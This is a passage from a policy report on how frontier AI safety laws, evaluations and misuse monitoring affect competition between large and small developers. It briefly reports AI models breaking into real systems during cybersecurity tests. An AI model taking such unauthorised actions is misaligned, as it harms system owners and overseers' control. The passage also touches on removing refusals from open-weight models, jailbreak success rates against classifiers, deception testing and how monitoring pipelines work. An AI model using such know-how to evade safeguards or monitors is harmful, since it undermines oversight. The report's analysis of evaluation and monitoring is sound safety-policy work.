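The EU's computing threshold is ten times lower, but a developer above it can avoid the extra duties by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The EU can also designate a smaller model it considers dangerous, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains. The American revenue test counts the whole company and its affiliates. BSA, a software industry association, was responding to an earlier draft of California's bill that set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The legislature later raised the threshold, which exempted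 many more companies from the strictest duties.

The states have also limited the cost of complying with several laws at once. New York's governor secured amendments that brought its law closer to California's, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (2026). *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes how all three states let developers meet some of the duties by following an equivalent federal standard. The savings matter most to companies that have few lawyers but are large enough for the laws to cover them.

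The duties are fairly light for companies that already do this safety work. CSIS, a Washington think tank, found that the laws share core requirements to assess a model's dangers, reduce them, and publish a safety framework. States dropped or rejected the more demanding proposals, and the laws that passed resemble what leading developers were already doing. Illinois went further by requiring outside audits. In the American Enterprise Institute report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

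A size threshold that exempts small firms can reverse the advantage that a fixed cost gives to large ones. In the previous section's example, a requirement that cost each firm 120 closed the small firm, which had earned 100, and raised the large firm's profit by 355, from 2,025 to 2,380. If the law exempts the small firm, it stays open and still earns 100, while the large firm's profit falls by 120 to 1,905.

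CSIS notes that Anthropic proposed its own transparency framework to legislators while the states were debating their bills, and that the proposal covered only the largest developers and systems. This is some evidence against the suspicion that leading developers ask for regulation in order to burden their rivals, since a company that wanted to exclude small rivals would have had little reason to exempt them. Federal proposals may be different. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the investor David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, claimed that a draft bill written by Anthropic set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations and would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley. How far it would reach depends on whether the bill also has a revenue test, and on whether anyone raises the threshold as computing gets cheaper.

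### Growth past the line

A threshold protects companies only while they are small. Suppose a developer keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of revenue, and the full safety programme costs $5 million a year. Once the developer crosses the $500 million revenue line, it needs another $25 million in revenue to restore its previous profit. A company that doubles its revenue every year would grow by that much in about a month. A slow-growing company might prefer to stay below the line or sell to a larger company that already has a safety programme.

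The states apply the revenue line to the previous calendar year, which gives a growing company some notice. California and Illinois also put lighter duties on frontier developers below the line, so the cost doesn't arrive all at once. Even so, the companies that face the full cost for the first time are those that have just become large enough to challenge the leaders. In the American wage data, the burden is similarly heaviest on firms that are neither small nor very large.

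The compute threshold also covers more models each year, although lawmakers haven't changed it. When regulators first proposed 10²⁶ operations in 2023, training such a model cost about $100 million, according to O'Keefe and Frazier. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same training would cost $25 million by 2027. Epoch AI projects that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The Center for Data Innovation cites this projection and calls the result a compliance tax on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. This criticism applies more strongly to the threshold than to the American laws as a whole, because the heaviest duties also depend on revenue, and one developer may account for several of the 200 models.

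Revenue is an imperfect measure too. A retailer with $1 billion in sales would face the strictest duties if it trained a large enough model. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and hardly any sales would not, though it could pay for a safety programme far more easily than a company with thin profits. California can correct some of this over time. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page describes a review of the definitions, which aims to keep the top tier for "well-resourced" developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, still listed the choice of companies to cover among California's open decisions in November 2026.

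Exempting small companies weakens safety protections. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from a trade association of technology companies, objects that a small developer can build a model as risky as a large developer's. One way is distillation, or training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The smaller model can inherit much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the computing power. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the state removed that provision in March 2026. California's law covers only developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of computing power, so a start-up that only adjusts someone else's open-weight model would normally fall outside it.

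### Duties that arrive by contract

A developer exempt from a safety law may still have to comply because its customers insist. The websites in the GDPR study acted much like such customers. Each faced its own legal risk and managed it partly by choosing whom to do business with. An exemption would help a developer little if its customers wanted the same evidence from every vendor.

A bank choosing between AI models from a large developer and a small one could ask both for a published safety framework, test results and a way to report incidents. The large developer already has these because California requires them. The small one would have to produce them for this one sale or lose it. In Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*, executives of Trustible, which sells compliance software, argue that companies that merely use frontier models will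 also have to document risks and report them upwards. Trustible profits if businesses believe this, but the prediction is reasonable because a business that uses a model often has to answer for what the model does.

It is uncertain how far contracts will undo the exemptions in AI, because the laws are new and Illinois's framework requirement does not begin until 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). A standard form that many customers accept would reduce the cost, because a small developer could fill in one set of documents for all its customers when it might otherwise have to answer a different questionnaire for each. The GDPR case suggests that a standard form would reduce paperwork more than it would help win sales, since websites kept Google and Facebook even though both stayed outside the common standard.

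### Whether AI will make compliance cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier, of the Institute for Law & AI, argue that AI will remove much of the cost of compliance. They expect AI agents to run safety evaluations, attack other models to find weaknesses, watch for incidents, follow changes in the law, and write the reports regulators require. Most of these tasks happen on a computer, which makes them suitable for automation.

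Some compliance costs would remain even with automation. An AI agent can't guard a data centre, and some tests need human testers by design. Automation also can't shorten a waiting period. If a law made developers wait six months before releasing a model's weights, they would lose six months of sales however much of their compliance work they had automated. A small company that depends on one new product might suffer more from such a delay than a large company with ten products.

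Their main proposal is an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a law until software can do most of the compliance work cheaply. Their example is a law against exporting, without permission, the weights of a model that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. At present human experts have to do much of the testing for that ability, which a large company can afford and a small one may not. Under the trigger, the law would start one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found an automated test that met these conditions:

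- It wrongly flags no more than 1% of harmless models and misses no more than 1% of dangerous ones.
- It costs no more than $10,000 per model.
- Every company that the law covers can buy it on fair and non-discriminatory terms.
- It produces a summary that a person can easily check.

The $10,000 figure is illustrative, not a measured price. The table uses it to make a rough comparison of the cost of five such tests a year with the €400,000 estimate for the EU's AI Act, ignoring the difference between dollars and euros.

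| Annual revenue | Compliance cost of 400,000 | Five tests at 10,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 20% | 2.5% |
| 10 million | 4% | 0.5% |
| 500 million | 0.08% | 0.01% |

In both columns, the smallest company still pays a share of its revenue 250 times as large as the share the largest company pays. Automation would still help the smallest company, because its decision to stay in business depends on the size of its own bill. Many start-ups could survive a cost of 2.5% of revenue, but few could survive 20%. A trigger also has an advantage over a size threshold, because it limits the cost for every company and sets no size cutoff for companies to grow past.

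The saving may not reach small developers in full. The leading laboratories own the most capable models and can use them for their own compliance work before anyone else has access. Suppliers of approved compliance software could also become a new point of control. O'Keefe and Frazier see this risk and suggest that regulators approve such tools only when several vendors offer them. But they also propose that a company that properly uses an approved tool be presumed to have obeyed the law, which would make the tool hard to do without.

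Cheaper compliance may also lead regulators to ask for more of it, which is the ratchet effect from Puller's model. If the cost of a test falls from $400,000 to $10,000, a regulator might reasonably require it for every new version of an AI model. The public would probably be safer, but a small developer could end up paying about as much in total as before.

A more serious weakness of the trigger is its timing. A dangerous ability may appear in AI models before anyone can test for it cheaply and accurately, in which case the law would not apply when people most needed it. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge this and leave policymakers to decide whether they would rather regulate too early or too late. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, it seems unwise to wait for a $10,000 test to protect small developers when a government could pay for the expensive test itself.

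## Evaluations: which parts can be kept from rivals

The British government already pays for some expensive tests. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated computer network that an AI model tries to break into). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the network in every run they completed.

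A rival developer would need seven things to make its own version of such a test. The hardest to get are private test items and experienced judgement.

| Part | Who has it | Main cost | Can a rival get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat description | Governments and developers | Expert time | Usually, since many are public |
| Test items | Whoever wrote them | Months of expert work for a hard test | Public items yes, private ones only through their owner |
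| Harness | Anyone | Staff time to set it up | Yes, for free |
| Computing power | Developers and cloud companies | Model usage | Yes, at a price |
| Human comparison group | Whoever recruited it | Pay and supervision | The results, if the owner publishes them |
| Scoring | Whoever wrote the items | Little if automatic, expert hours if not | Usually |
| Judgement of the result | Experienced staff | Salaries | Only by hiring or engaging them |

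### From a threat to a score

A threat description specifies the harm a test is about and the ability that would make that harm likely. OpenAI has published one for cyberattacks, which any rival can adopt for free. A model reaches the company's "Critical" level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches that level if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets.

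Turning the definition into test items is much harder, because nobody can test a model by letting it attack real power stations. AISI built a realistic substitute, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberate weak path for models to find. A small developer could hire a security company, but it could hardly expect a government agency to review its design.

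Scoring is easy when a computer can check whether the attack worked, but testers can still score the same runs in different ways. The Last Ones, an earlier AISI range, has 32 steps. AISI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished all of them in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps but never finished. Opus 4.6 therefore scores 50% when measured by steps and zero when measured by completed attacks. Someone has to judge which measure better reflects the danger, because a harness can't.

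Testers can reuse some of the data they collect from people. To learn whether a model makes untrained people more dangerous, they can give one group the model and another group only the internet. Paying forty people $50 an hour for 16 hours would cost $32,000, before supervision and laboratory space. Testers need a new group for each new model, but they can reuse the internet-only group's results for a while. Other human data stays useful for longer. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, rates models by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks they can complete. Once METR has timed people on a task, it can use those times for every later model.

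### Free harnesses

The harness is the part developers are least able to keep from rivals. AISI released its own harness, Inspect, in May 2024. AISI's *Inspect* documentation describes ready-made components for writing prompts, letting a model use tools, holding long conversations and having one model grade another. Inspect carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the software. AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) shows a new version on 26 September 2026, so the project is still active.

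A companion collection, Inspect Evals, offers more than 200 evaluations that run on any model. AISI included most of the benchmarks that frontier developers commonly report. A start-up can therefore report results on many of the same benchmarks as a large laboratory without writing its own questions.

Other testers rely on Inspect too. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, dropped its own harness after trying Inspect for three months. AISI quotes Apollo's explanation that Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR has built an open-source cloud platform on top of Inspect and is one of its code contributors, who number more than 240. Inspect is close to a commons, although it still depends heavily on AISI's budget.

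Developers release tools as well. Anthropic published Petri in October 2025 under the same licence. In Petri, one model converses with the model being tested, and another grades the transcripts for deception and other misbehaviour. Petri runs on Inspect, and AISI used an early version of Petri when it tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave up little by releasing it, because rivals don't take Anthropic's customers by testing their own models more thoroughly.

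Testers who use a free harness still need a sealed environment for running untrusted code, a way to record and control calls to models, and computers to run the models on. AISI says that every team attempting serious evaluation has had to develop much of this from scratch. It has now published an Engineering Playbook that describes its own set-up and links to the code that is open. Tools like these lower the fixed cost of safety for every developer, which most helps the firm that was closest to leaving the market.

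### Building a test and running it

The Zero Energy results separate two costs that people often confuse. The table gives Constantin's figures for the cost of model usage in a typical successful run.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

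The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve runs at the median price cost roughly $2,000, which almost any company that trains models can afford. That is well below the $10,000 per model that O'Keefe and Frazier gave as an example of an affordable test. These figures exclude the cost of the staff who supervise the runs and the machines that host the network.

Building the range cost far more than a run on it. AISI reports that construction took five months. If five specialists worked on it throughout, at $250,000 a year each including overheads, it would have cost about $520,000, as much as 3,100 runs at $168. A developer that built such a range alone and tested two models would pay about $262,000 per model. If ten developers shared the range and each tested two models, they would pay about $28,000 per model. Sharing saves money mainly on construction, because each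 developer still pays for its own runs.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones by April 2026. AISI then built harder ranges, and OpenAI's models beat the hardest one the first time AISI tested them on it. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected it to last much longer. A $520,000 range costs $260,000 a year if it stays useful for two years, but over $1 million a year if it has to be replaced every six months. It is therefore hard for a private test to last long enough to count as a moat, but the constant need for new ones favours companies that can afford to keep building them.

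A test that no longer separates the leading models can still be useful to developers further behind. Zero Energy no longer distinguishes GPT-6.2 Astra from GPT-6 Astra except on speed and price, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it. A developer whose model is several months behind the leaders could use Zero Energy to learn whether its model can do what GPT-5.6 Sol could not. Frontier developers would lose very little by sharing their old ranges.

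Computing costs are higher for longer tests and for whole programmes. On The Last Ones, AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, per attempt. At an illustrative average price of $1 per million tokens, an attempt that used the full allowance would cost $100. AISI gave three models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 15 attempts each at up to 10 million tokens, or at most $10 per attempt, and five at up to 100 million.

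*The case for AGI safety products*, a personal essay by a member of Apollo Research, predicts that an organisation could spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027, with AI doing much of the work of designing tests, attacking models and monitoring them. Even $10 million would pay for almost 60,000 runs of Zero Energy at the median price. No small developer needs that many runs, but it might fall behind a large developer that uses such a budget to find failures nobody had thought to test for.

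Testers can save some of this money with optstop, a free tool from AISI that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. If the first 200 of 1,000 questions are enough, a tester can skip the other 800.

### Private items and scarce judgement

A rival that can't build a cyber range can rent one. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* offers dozens of ready-made scenarios, custom ones and fully managed hosting, and lists AISI as a customer. As long as SpecterOps sells to all developers on similar terms, a large developer gains no control over rivals' access by buying the service.

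Irregular, a private company that tests models' hacking skills, has its own sets of challenges, including FrontierCyber, in which models try to find new flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on hard FrontierCyber challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, and that neither model solved any of the most difficult ones. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra always did. A developer that saw only the Zero Energy results might overestimate what GPT-6 Astra can break into, and one that saw only the FrontierCyber results might underestimate how much the models had improved. Developers therefore need several good tests, and one with access to a single free range is still at a disadvantage to a rival with ten.

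Evaluation items about biology are harder to share or rent because a good question about making a pathogen can reveal which step usually goes wrong. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 gives the threshold for its virology tasks but not the tasks themselves. The safety reasons for keeping such items secret are strong and would apply even if Anthropic had no competitors.

Developers also keep tests of their models' research skills to themselves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on internal evaluation suites and monitoring, and on a survey of how staff used the models, none of which was public. A rival could run its own staff survey cheaply, but it would have to write its own research tasks and work out what score would be worrying.

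Developers do control access to internal versions of their models, which gives them power over outside testers but very little over competitors. AISI tested OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards off, which only OpenAI could arrange. A rival doesn't need those versions to test its own models, because it already has its own versions without safeguards.

Outsiders can test an open-weight model without permission, and they can often train away its refusals. AISI has tested the cyber skills of open-weight models, including on The Last Ones, and found a smaller gap with the frontier than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. So an open-weight developer can get a serious government test without paying for it, though it can't choose the date or decide what happens to the results.

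People who can interpret results are probably the scarcest part of an evaluation. *The case for AGI safety products* argues that those who understand the most serious risks mainly work at nonprofits and frontier developers, and that a company interested only in profit would struggle to replace their years of experience. The essay comes from Apollo Research, which sells monitoring products and so has a commercial interest in this argument. But the Zero Energy tests give it a little support, because a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, even though specialists had spent months on the range. An inexperienced team might not have noticed, or might not have known how far to discount the result.

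The same essay warns that more profitable work can draw companies away from selling safety tests. A laboratory that buys safety tests may also want tests of general ability, or practice tasks for training its models, and will pay more for them. If the best test writers spend their time on practice tasks for the largest laboratories, smaller developers will have fewer people to hire, even if nobody tried to exclude them.

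### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's recent work at Anthropic shows how much an outside evaluator can depend on a developer. The question was how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speedup came from AI doing research. No public benchmark could measure this because the evidence was in Anthropic's records.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic also showed METR a private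 version of its August risk report.

The access went further than METR had expected, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received the chance to use the models themselves.

The nonprofit METR had sole control over the methods and conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR said that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say where it had relied on redacted evidence, and it included a table of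 the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that reasonable changes to the benchmark analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. With a range this wide, the choice of a best estimate depends heavily on evidence that readers can't see.

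The private risk report shows why that evidence matters. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but readers would probably have imagined a smaller number.

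Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details that could help other laboratories go faster. That concern is reasonable, because the same document can contain both safety evidence and trade secrets. An open standard could specify which questions an assessment must answer and how the evaluator reports redactions, but it couldn't make Anthropic's research data safe to publish.

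The redactions alone aren't a moat, because a rival can sell models and obey the law without Anthropic's research data. The evaluator's time is a more likely bottleneck. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about 28 person-weeks, so a team of ten could do at most 18 such assessments a year, even with no holidays or other work. METR lists five large companies as past partners in pilot risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If customers began to expect a METR assessment, a small developer might have to wait for one, even though METR charges nothing. Accrediting more evaluators would shorten the wait.

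Anthropic has since gone further. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR researchers would get the same level of access as employees for safety reviews. This should help METR find problems it wouldn't have known to ask about, but it helps the public only as far as METR can publish what it finds.

### Who has bought the toolmakers

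A developer could also gain control by buying a tool its rivals use. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, a 23-person company whose software attacks AI applications to find weaknesses such as data leaks. Webster and D'Angelo report in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the software and that teams at over a quarter of the 500 largest American companies relied on it.

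OpenAI and Promptfoo both promised to keep developing the open-source version. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, added that it would continue to support models from many providers. The code is under the MIT licence, so anyone can keep using and changing the versions already released, whatever OpenAI decides. The licence doesn't oblige OpenAI to publish new work, and the people who know the software best now work for OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it tests.

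OpenAI also planned to build compliance reports and Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents in businesses. This could raise switching costs even if the free version stays excellent, because customers would keep their test records inside Frontier. It is important to watch whether new features reach the free version at about the same time as Frontier, and whether they work equally well with rivals' models.

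Companies that don't train frontier models have bought other toolmakers:

- Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, agreed in August to buy Arize for $915 million (Whiting (2026), in *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition*). Arize makes tools for evaluating AI applications during development and in use. The purchase was complete by early October, as Daws (2026), in *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability*, reported.
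- Beacon bought Haize Labs, which attacks AI systems to find their faults, and will use its work at 45 software companies, according to Dina (2026), in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’*.
- Red Hat, a supplier of open-source software, bought Chatterbox Labs for its safety tests and guardrails, which work with any developer's model.

These buyers have less reason than OpenAI to favour one model over another, since their customers use many different models. SecurityWeek counted 13 deals involving AI companies among the 426 cybersecurity mergers and acquisitions it tracked in 2025, up from eight the year before. Thirteen deals are too few to show that anyone is cornering the market. Arize's price suggests that a small developer would struggle to buy its own toolmaker, but the developer can still use Inspect for free.

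### A simulated market for tests

Keeping test items secret should make scores more trustworthy. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to examine what other effects secrecy might have. The simulation includes six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the news media, four kinds of investor and 51 groups of customers. In some runs, language models play the organisations and decide each month where to spend money, while in others the organisations follow fixed rules.

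Each developer's model has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. A benchmark gives each ability a weight, and the score is:

score = sum of (ability × weight) + random error

The evaluator publishes each model's best score so far. Developers never see the exact weights, but they learn about them from the difference between their expected and actual scores. They then divide their budgets among research, safety and product work. Customers choose a model partly by its scores, but their satisfaction depends on its true abilities and their needs. The main result is the gap between a model's score on a benchmark and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match what it measures.

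Dave and colleagues compared benchmarks with public items and weights with benchmarks that withheld them. Secrecy narrowed the gap on most of the 13 benchmarks but widened it on a few, because a private set of questions can weight the abilities differently from the public set.

A simplified example shows how a test score can differ from customer satisfaction without anyone cheating. Suppose a model scores 80 in coding and 50 in safety, and customers care equally about both, so their satisfaction is 65. A public test that gives coding 70% of the weight produces a score of 71, which is 6 too high. A private test with equal weights produces 65, which closes the gap. But if the private questions happen to give coding 90% of the weight, the score is 77 and the gap doubles to 12.

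A simulation like this can show that a mechanism is possible and which assumptions it needs, but not how common it is among real benchmarks. Dave and colleagues set the customers' needs by hand and describe their simulation as a way to generate hypotheses. Customer satisfaction is also a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because a model that is excellent at hacking might satisfy all its paying customers.

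The secret tests in the simulation belong to an evaluator that scores all six developers, and they are equally secret from each. A developer that wrote its own private test could study every question and train for what it measures, while its rivals would see only the published score. Secrecy held by an independent evaluator may even help small developers, because a large budget for practising on the test is worth less when no developer has the questions. Researchers could test this with real data by checking whether the largest developers' lead shrinks when an evaluator moves from public questions to private ones.

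## Monitoring: the advantage of seeing more misuse, and how sharing reduces it

A company needs customers to observe misuse, and the developer with the most users sees the most of it and can train better detectors on it. Evaluations don't depend on market share in this way, because anyone with enough money can build a cyber range. Internet platforms had the same imbalance with child-abuse images and terrorist videos, and they narrowed it by sharing what they had found.

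### From a conversation to a reviewer

A monitoring stack takes in users' prompts, the model's answers, a record of any tools the model used, and some account history. It flags signs of forbidden uses, such as fraud, hacking or work on weapons, and of misbehavior by the model. Careful review is expensive, so developers usually review in stages. A cheap classifier screens everything, a more capable AI model reviews what the classifier flags, and trained staff read the few cases that remain. Staff can dismiss a flag, warn the user, close the account or, in serious cases, tell the police.

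Having a lot of data helps only if someone searches the right part of it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The search covered Anthropic's own test and training records, not customers' conversations. A first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, about 2%. Claude reviewed those, and the search ended with four incidents. Anthropic already knew of all four by then, but an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three. That search had missed a set of transcripts that staff came across later, while gathering material for METR.

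### What ten thousand examples are worth

Suppose one conversation in a million is a serious attack. A provider with ten billion conversations a year then sees 10,000 attacks, and one with ten million sees ten.

With ten examples, the small provider can hardly tell how good its classifier is. If the classifier catches nine of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anything from 56% to almost 100%. If the large provider's classifier catches 9,000 of 10,000, the true rate is within about one percentage point of 90%.

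More examples also improve the classifier itself, but by less and less. As an illustration, suppose that a classifier trained on *n* real attacks misses this share of new ones:

share missed = 2% + 40% ÷ √n

| Examples | Attacks missed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 14.6% |
| 100 | 6.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | 2.4% |
| 60,000 | 2.2% |

Going from ten examples to 1,000 cuts the missed share by more than 11 percentage points, and the next 9,000 examples cut it by less than one point. The formula is invented, but this pattern of diminishing returns is typical of machine learning. The 2% floor represents cases that no number of examples would settle, such as those where expert reviewers disagree.

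The large provider's more lasting advantage is that it encounters new kinds of attack more often. If a new kind appears once in every billion conversations, the large provider encounters it about every five weeks and the small one about once a century.

Size helps much less with false alarms, because even the small provider has millions of harmless conversations to learn from. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 gives the large provider ten million false alarms and the small one 10,000. Both have about 1,000 false alarms for every real attack. If a second stage lets through one in 1,000 of those false alarms, the large provider's reviewers have about 20,000 cases to read, half of them real, and the small provider's have 20. At ten minutes a case, that is about 3,300 hours of work for the large provider and a little over three for the small one. The cost of review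 therefore depends mostly on the number of cases, which is easier on small firms than a fixed cost. But the small provider still needs someone on call who can recognise a serious biological threat, however few cases arrive.

Developers can also generate examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) had a language model write training examples for classifiers from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. In a test with 10,000 artificial attack prompts, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the model protected by the classifiers. The classifiers increased the share of ordinary traffic that was blocked by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. A developer with no customers could copy this method, although it would need experts to write the list and check the results.

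### Shared fingerprints of known material

Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid built PhotoDNA in 2009 to find known images of child abuse. It turns a picture into a hash, a string of numbers that identifies the picture and hardly changes when the picture is resized. A platform compares the hash of each upload with a list of hashes from a body such as America's National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), whose staff have confirmed what the images show. The platform never needs copies of the known images.

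Microsoft offers PhotoDNA free to organisations that pass its vetting, and since 2015 it has run a cloud version for those that don't want to host the software. The hash lists have separate terms. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, supplies its list to members for a fee that rises with company size.

This removes nearly all of the advantage of scale for known images, because a forum with 1,000 users can check uploads against the same kind of list that Facebook uses. It doesn't help find new images, which platforms have to detect with classifiers or users' reports.

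Take-up of PhotoDNA by small platforms seems to have been disappointing, though the evidence is indirect. More than 1,600 companies had registered to report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC in 2023, but only 245 sent any reports that year. Some of the others may have had nothing to report, but many probably hadn't looked. Companies can also report without using PhotoDNA, so the figures don't measure its use directly. Ofcom, the British regulator, now requires file-sharing services at high risk of hosting this material to use hash matching, whatever their size. That rule would be much harder to defend if each service had to compile its own list of hashes.

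Microsoft keeps the PhotoDNA algorithm confidential, so outsiders have struggled to check its accuracy. Farid has put the rate of false matches at about one in 50 billion. Mistakes can also happen at other stages. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported in 2022 that Irish police had received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC in 2020, confirmed 852 as child-abuse material and found that 471 were not. Those referrals came from every detection method, so the figures don't measure PhotoDNA's error rate, but they show why someone has to review a match before acting on it.

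Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube applied the same idea to terrorist images and videos. They agreed to share hashes in 2016, and in 2017 they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which is now an independent non-profit. A technology company can join if it bans terrorist content, can receive and act on reports, publishes regular transparency reports and publicly commits to respecting human rights. Each member decides what to do about a match.

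After the Christchurch mosque attacks in 2019, Facebook said it had added more than 800 visually distinct versions of the attacker's video to the database. No small platform could have collected so many by itself. Yet by 2020 only 13 services had access, and two of them, Instagram and LinkedIn, belonged to founding companies. JustPaste.it, a tiny Polish text-sharing site, was one of the few small services with access. The number of services with access is also a poor measure of how much terrorist material the small ones found.

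Human-rights groups object that nobody outside GIFCT can inspect the entries. One wrong entry can cause many mistaken removals. In 2022, Meta's Oversight Board described a case in which a reviewer had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to Meta's internal list. Meta's systems then removed the cartoon wherever people posted it. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won. In a shared database, the same mistake could spread to every member.

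Hashes would help less with AI misuse because two people who want the same dangerous help rarely ask for it in the same words, while copies of a video are nearly identical. AI developers would instead have to share examples of misuse, descriptions of new methods or trained classifiers, and sharing examples can expose users' private conversations.

### Free classifiers and review tools

Trained classifiers are already publicly available. In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, an open-weight model that labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Inan and colleagues at Meta trained it on about 14,000 labelled prompts and answers, not much more than the 10,000 attacks the large provider in the example sees in a year. In their tests, where a score of 1 means catching every harmful item without false alarms, Llama Guard scored 0.847 on OpenAI's own moderation data and OpenAI's moderation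 service scored 0.856. On ToxicChat, a test made from real users' prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.626 and OpenAI's service 0.588. Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, also classifies images. Meta licenses the models for free, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users have to ask permission.

OpenAI went further in October 2025 by releasing gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes under a permissive licence. A developer writes rules in ordinary language, and the model reasons about whether a message breaks them, so a small developer can start without any labelled attacks. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had to apply several sets of rules to the same message and get every one right. The larger version did this for about 46% of messages, compared with 43% for GPT-5 with reasoning, which was then OpenAI's leading closed model. On ToxicChat, the larger version scored slightly lower than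 GPT-5.

OpenAI also warned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better on complex risks, so the large provider's data retains some value. Reasoning about every message is also slow and expensive, and OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select which messages to reason about.

These results suggest that a small developer can nearly match closed systems in everyday moderation. They are much weaker evidence about biology or cyberattacks, where developers publish few of their test cases. Text classifiers also don't replace a probe like the one Anthropic uses, which reads the model's internal activity. A probe works only for the model it was trained on, so a rival couldn't use Anthropic's but could train one on its own model.

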